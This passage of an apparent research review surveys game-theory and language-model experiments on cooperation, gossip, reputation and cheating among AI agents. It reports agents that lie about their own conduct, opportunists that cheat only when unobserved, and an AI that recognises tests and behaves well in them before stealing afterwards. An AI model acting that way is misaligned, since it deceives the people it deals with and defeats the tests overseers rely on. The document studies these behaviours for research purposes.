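| Coalition: share with cooperators, but not with those who are overly generous | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 59.0 |
| Generous: always share | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 48.1 |
| Selfish: never share | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 40.4 |

The selfish strategy came last even though every decision was final and no player had a history. The generous strategy came second to last because several others did not share with it, either because it would share with them whatever they did or because it shared with the selfish strategy. A scrupulous agent refuses to cheat but has no obligation to give, so it could adopt Mirror, which kept everything only when it met the selfish strategy, and still finish first.

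The scoring rule helped the cooperators because Glass assumed that extra money is worth less to those who already have a lot. Receiving a share therefore added about five times as much to a player's score as giving one away subtracted. Selfishness took over when two players gained less by sharing with each other than by each keeping everything. Language models read the strategies fairly consistently, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each agreeing with Claude Opus 4.6 on more than 96% of decisions.

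### Partners who think alike

An agent may also cooperate because it expects its partner to reason as it does. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma thinks the other will make the same choice with probability x. Cooperating earns 3x on average and defecting earns x + 5(1 − x), so cooperating is better if x is above 5/7, or about 71%. Many philosophers reject this reasoning, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

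In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to their partner in a single prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never at 100%.

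A cheat could easily abuse this by announcing a high similarity score and then defecting, and a partner that believed the score would have no protection. Kundu and colleagues found that the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. Three models cooperated at least some of the time when told that a score existed but was unavailable.

### Simulating the other player

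Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which only one player can simulate the other. In their example, Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told it to steal, Bobble gets $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without more information, she keeps her money in the bank.

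Now suppose Bobble shares the AI's code, and Alice can pay $7,000 to run a simulation that shows exactly what the AI will do. If she always paid, Bobble would never cheat, and she would be wasting her $7,000. In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice runs the simulation only some of the time, and Bobble sometimes cheats.

1. Bobble cheats with probability p. Trusting blindly instead of simulating saves Alice $7,000 but costs her $100,000 whenever Bobble cheats. She is indifferent when 100,000p = 7,000, so p is 7%.
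2. Bobble earns $25,000 by being honest. Cheating earns $150,000, but only if Alice hasn't simulated. Bobble is indifferent when she trusts blindly one time in six.

Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, so both do better than if she walked away. If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would run it just as often, but Bobble would cheat 1% of the time instead of 7%. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that if distrust is the only obstacle to a deal, a cheap enough simulation allows an outcome that both sides prefer. Even if simulation is free, there is still an equilibrium in which Alice walks away, because she has no reason to do business with a Bobble that always cheats.

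In this example, knowing that Bobble would never cheat would be worth $8,750 to Alice, because she could skip the simulation and gain the full $25,000. A scrupulous Bobble could ask for some of that $8,750 as a higher fee, and so could an opportunistic one that passed for scrupulous.

Being easy to simulate can also do harm. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two people consider starting a business, and one would protect her profits with a password. If her partner can simulate her choice of password, he can steal the money. She expects this and refuses to start the business, which leaves both of them worse off.

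### Is this the program that will act?

Reading or simulating a program helps only if the same program later makes the decision. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might supply fake code, or change the real code after sharing it. In Glass's game this can't happen, because the language model carries out the strategy that everyone has read. The simplest way to get the same assurance elsewhere is for a neutral party to run both programs, but then both sides have to trust that party, as in escrow. A cryptographic proof that an agent's configuration hasn't changed, like the one by Lin and colleagues, requires less trust. Neither method stops an owner from bypassing the program and moving the money by hand.

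Simulation also works only if the agent can't tell it from reality, or can't act on the difference. An AI that recognises the simulation can behave perfectly in it and steal afterwards, and language models are already good at recognising tests. This is harder to prevent when the prize is very large, because such a prize is easy to spot and hard to fake convincingly. Alice can give a simulated AI a simulated $100,000, but an AI that is waiting for control of a whole market may reasonably suspect that any apparent offer of it is a test.

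## Reputation experiments with AI agents

Language models can play donation and trust games much as human volunteers do, and researchers can replay a game with the same models while changing only the information they receive. In most of these experiments, researchers tell each model to earn as much as it can, so the results mainly show when self-interest leads a model to behave well.

### Ten generations of donors

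Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Each population had 12 agents, all using the same model and starting with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, a donor could give up any part of its holdings, and the recipient got twice that amount. No pair met twice, and the agents didn't know how many rounds there would be. A donor saw what share of its holdings the recipient had last given away, what the agent that received that gift had given the round before, and so on, going back up to three rounds.

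After the last round, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole experiment five times with each model. Only the Claude populations became clearly more cooperative, and only in three of their five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation grows only if it starts above some threshold, although five runs are too few to establish this.

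Because the poorest agents drop out, the experiment also gives some idea of whether generosity helps an agent survive. In the best Claude run, which had the most cooperative population, selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations but not in the others. In the best GPT-4o run, it favoured them in two.

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their own wealth to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's. The Claude populations grew richer with this option, though they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

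### Gossip among strangers

Vallinder and Hughes gave donors an accurate record of past gifts, but in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents had to rely on what other agents told them. Nine agents played 36 rounds of a donation game, just enough for every pair to meet once. A donor who helped lost 1, and the recipient gained 5. The recipient then published a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and was free to lie.

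Zhu and colleagues tested eight models separately, with five runs in each condition. In the open-ended game, they told the agents that play would continue indefinitely. In another version, they told them it would stop after round 36. The table shows how often donors helped. Zhu and colleagues class the first four models listed as reasoning models and the rest as chat models.

| Model | Open-ended, no gossip | Open-ended, gossip | Known end, gossip |
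|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Gossip greatly increased cooperation in the open-ended game, but the reasoning models almost never helped when they knew the game would end, as backward induction predicts. The averages for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B are imprecise, with standard errors of 16 and 24 percentage points, because their runs varied widely.

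The two most cooperative reasoning models also helped more when future rewards were worth more. With these payoffs, helping is worthwhile only if the discount factor, γ, is at least 0.2. When Zhu and colleagues set it at 0.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never helped and o4-mini helped 1% of the time. At 0.5, they helped 80% and 97% of the time. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) find in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that cooperation among simple programs that learn by trial and error requires γq > c/b, which is Nowak and Sigmund's condition with future rewards discounted. By this condition, donors in Zhu and colleagues' experiment would have to know a recipient's reputation more than 40% of the time at γ = 0.5.

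The prompts may have encouraged such calculation. They described the agents as rational and far-sighted, and explained how to check whether an agent would gain by departing from a strategy. But DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini helped every time in the open-ended game even without that explanation.

o4-mini behaved almost exactly as an opportunist should. It refused when nobody would hear about it, helped when everybody would, and stopped helping when the game had a known end. This is good evidence that gossip can reward conduct, but the same agents would presumably cheat whenever they expected no gossip.

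GPT-4o Mini looks more principled, since it helped 96% of the time even though the game had a known end, and every time when future payoffs were worth almost nothing. But its partners were copies of itself that helped just as readily, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have fared among opportunists.

Agents also need to understand what a rating means. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 and the agents weren't told what these meant, o4-mini's cooperation fell to 20%. It rose to 99% when the researchers explained that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. Even with this explanation, Qwen3-235B helped only 36% of the time, about half as often as with written messages. A registry such as ERC-8004, which accepts almost any number as a rating, could confuse agents even if every reviewer were honest.

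### Defectors and liars

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that never helped and never gossiped. Other agents helped it less and less as its refusals accumulated and gossip about them spread. A persistent defector does best with its first few partners, so it has a reason to change its name often.

In another test, two attackers refused to help anyone, praised each other and falsely accused the honest agents. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Agents could compare accusations with their own experience, and the more capable models learned to discount false ones. But two liars in a small group are a milder threat than the thousands of identities an attacker might create online.

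Letting donors describe their own conduct did more damage. In this version, a donor could refuse to help and then announce that it had helped, while the recipient still published its own account.

| Model | Helped, recipients' reports only | Helped, donors also report | Donors' reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
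| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |

In the first round, one Qwen3-235B agent explained that refusing to help would save it 1 unit. It added that the recipient would contradict its claim to have helped, but later partners might not know whom to believe. No Qwen3-235B agent ever helped, so they all earned nothing.

Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that lying was short-sighted is true of a population in which everybody lies, but a single liar among honest agents might do much better. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner was perfectly honest, but this is weak evidence about its character, because its stated reason was that a bad reputation would deprive it of future help.

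### Selling to wary buyers

Zhu and colleagues also created a market with six sellers and six buyers, where cheating meant supplying low-quality goods. A seller chose high or low quality, and the buyer chose a customised product for 3, a standard one for 1, or nothing. The table shows what each earned from a sale, with the seller's profit first.

| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
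| **High quality** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A seller of good products earns 2 if the buyer trusts it and orders a customised product, but nothing if the buyer is cautious and buys the standard one. Whichever the buyer chooses, selling low quality earns the seller 1 more in the short run.

When buyers could publish reviews, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's sellers increased their share of high-quality products from 11% to 99%. Its buyers chose the customised product 95% of the time, up from 8%, and sellers' average earnings rose from 1.06 to 1.91. Reviews also raised the high-quality share to 99% for Kimi-K2's sellers, but its buyers chose the customised product only 38% of the time, and sellers earned 0.76 on average, compared with 1.05 without reviews. That drop is small enough to be chance, but the payoffs could also produce it, because a seller that pays for quality gets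 nothing back if buyers don't respond to good reviews.

It is unclear how much partner choice this market allowed. Zhu and colleagues say buyers chose their sellers, but each buyer's instructions named the seller it was paired with. If buyers could only accept or refuse that seller, a seller with a good reputation could get larger orders but not more customers.

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a reputation system for multi-agent systems (MASs) in a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing game and an investment game. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner and gave the partner a score between −1 and 1. It then decided whether to gossip about the partner and whether to keep a link for future dealings. In all three games, cooperation collapsed without the reputation system and lasted with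 it. Agents with good reputations formed close-knit clusters and cut their links to exploiters.

These agents preferred to pass on good news, whereas Ren and colleagues say people prefer to pass on bad news. That would make cheats harder to identify, since customers might hear nothing about them. Zhu and colleagues also note that the population included altruistic agents from the start. The results therefore suggest that reputation can help good agents find one another, but not that it would make a population of opportunists cooperate.

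### Different models in one game

A model that cooperates with its own copies may do badly when it plays with different models. Tewolde and colleagues had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play with one another. In the reputation version of their four social dilemmas, players changed partners every round and could see what a partner had done in the last three rounds. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

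Reputation helped much less here than in most of Zhu and colleagues' tests. The average score rose from 0.07 with no record to 0.32 with one, on the scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. Keeping the same partner from round to round raised the score to 0.59. The two teams used different games, models and kinds of information, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to mixing models.

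The score fell to 0.23 when players could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. A player needs this information to tell whether a refusal was justified, but these models apparently could not use it well.

The models punished bad conduct more consistently than they rewarded good conduct. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected, but they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. This may only mean that cooperation declined over time, because only players in their first round had no history.

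GPT-4o's results come closest to showing whether reputation can protect an agent that cooperates too readily. Without records, this readiness left it with a score of −0.13, while the others scored between 0.09 and 0.14, and it died out when Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by payoff. With records of partners' own conduct, it scored 0.34, slightly above average and third of the six.

This is encouraging, but GPT-4o was not very scrupulous. It sometimes chose its moves at random to stay unpredictable, and it usually did not contribute in the public goods game. The scores also varied so much between games that its third place could be due to luck. Tewolde and colleagues did not simulate selection under reputation, so we don't know whether GPT-4o would have survived it.

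### Models as judges

An agent's reputation may increasingly depend on how language models interpret reports about it. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, studied which assessment rules such models use. They wrote 43,200 short cases in which one person helps another or refuses, and asked 21 models to call the first person good or bad. Each case included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the second person.

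With one exception, the models generally approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them. Their judgements varied more when the person in need of help was bad. Most approved of helping bad people too, but some of these models condemned refusing them, as under image scoring, while others excused it, as under simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and a few models leaned towards shunning.

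Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who adopted such rules, with help worth five times what the helper gave up. When everybody shared the same opinions, cooperation was about 96% under rules close to stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. When people formed their own opinions, cooperation nearly disappeared under Llama 3.3 70B's rule but stayed moderate under Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which was close to image scoring.

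A judge like Claude 3.5 Haiku would lower a scrupulous agent's reputation each time it turned away a known cheat, while a judge closer to simple standing would usually excuse the refusal. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. But instructing models to maximise cooperation moved them back towards image scoring, so a well-meaning operator could make them less fair to agents that avoid cheats.

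Nearly all the models also judged the same conduct differently depending on the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names. The setting of the story affected their judgments even more. An honest agent could therefore get a worse reputation than another agent with an identical record, and might never find out why.

Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players' conduct in every case that can arise in their three-player public goods game, putting each case to each model 50 times. Given only the basic facts, both models usually approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, whatever the other players' reputations. Wei and colleagues then either described the principles behind the leading eight or explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free-riding. With this help, the models more often accepted withholding when both partners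 had bad reputations. But they seldom accepted it when only one did, the case the stable rules depend on.

This leniency would let a scrupulous agent contribute, rather than free-ride on an innocent partner, without losing its good reputation. But it would also protect free-riders, who could keep benefiting from that agent's contributions.

### An experiment with private chances to cheat

We can't tell from these experiments whether scrupulous agents would outlast opportunists. Vallinder and Hughes let the richest agents survive, but every gift was visible to later partners. Zhu and colleagues tested one model at a time, apart from a few planted attackers. Tewolde and colleagues mixed their models but told all of them to maximise their own points. A better test would put scrupulous and opportunistic agents in the same market, give them chances to cheat in private, and let the more successful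 kind spread.

1. Researchers train two kinds of trustee from the same model, so that neither has an advantage in skill. Scrupulous trustees never keep money they have promised to return, and opportunists maximise their earnings. The researchers confirm beforehand that the two behave differently in private.
2. Trustors choose among several trustees or keep their money. They play the trust game from the first section, in which a trustee entrusted with money can return half and keep 6, or keep all 12.
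3. Before deciding, the trustee learns whether its choice will go on public record. Trustors receive their returns as a single sum at the end of each generation, so they can't easily work out who cheated them off the record.
4. After each generation, copies of the highest-earning trustees replace the lowest-earning ones. The researchers repeat this over many generations and far more than five runs.

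Suppose 80% of deals go on record. A careful opportunist returns half in those deals and keeps everything in the rest, so it earns 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.2 per deal. A scrupulous trustee earns 6. Their public records are identical, so trustors who rely on records will choose them equally often, and the opportunists will spread. To earn as much, scrupulous trustees would need 1.2 times as many deals. If only half of all deals went on record, they would need 1.5 times as many.

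Trustors would have good reason to look for scrupulous trustees. When 80% of deals are recorded, a trustor gets back 6 from a scrupulous trustee and an average of 4.8 from an opportunist, compared with 4 for keeping the money. When only half are recorded, the average return from an opportunist falls to 3, so a trustor who recognised one would refuse to deal with it.

The experiment would mainly compare trustors who see only the public record with trustors who also see evidence of character, such as a trustee's training instructions, its reasoning in earlier deals or the results of a deception probe. If scrupulous trustees declined in the first condition and spread in the second, the difference would measure their reward for character. The opportunists should know what evidence trustors will see and have a chance to fake it. Otherwise, the experiment would show only that trustors can recognise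 opportunists that aren't trying to hide.

The private deals also have to seem private to the trustees. An opportunist that suspects the researchers are watching may return the money, which would make it look scrupulous and hide the advantage the experiment is meant to measure. The researchers could look for signs of this suspicion in the trustees' reasoning and internal activity.

A further version could announce the final round in advance, which should make it more valuable to be known as scrupulous.
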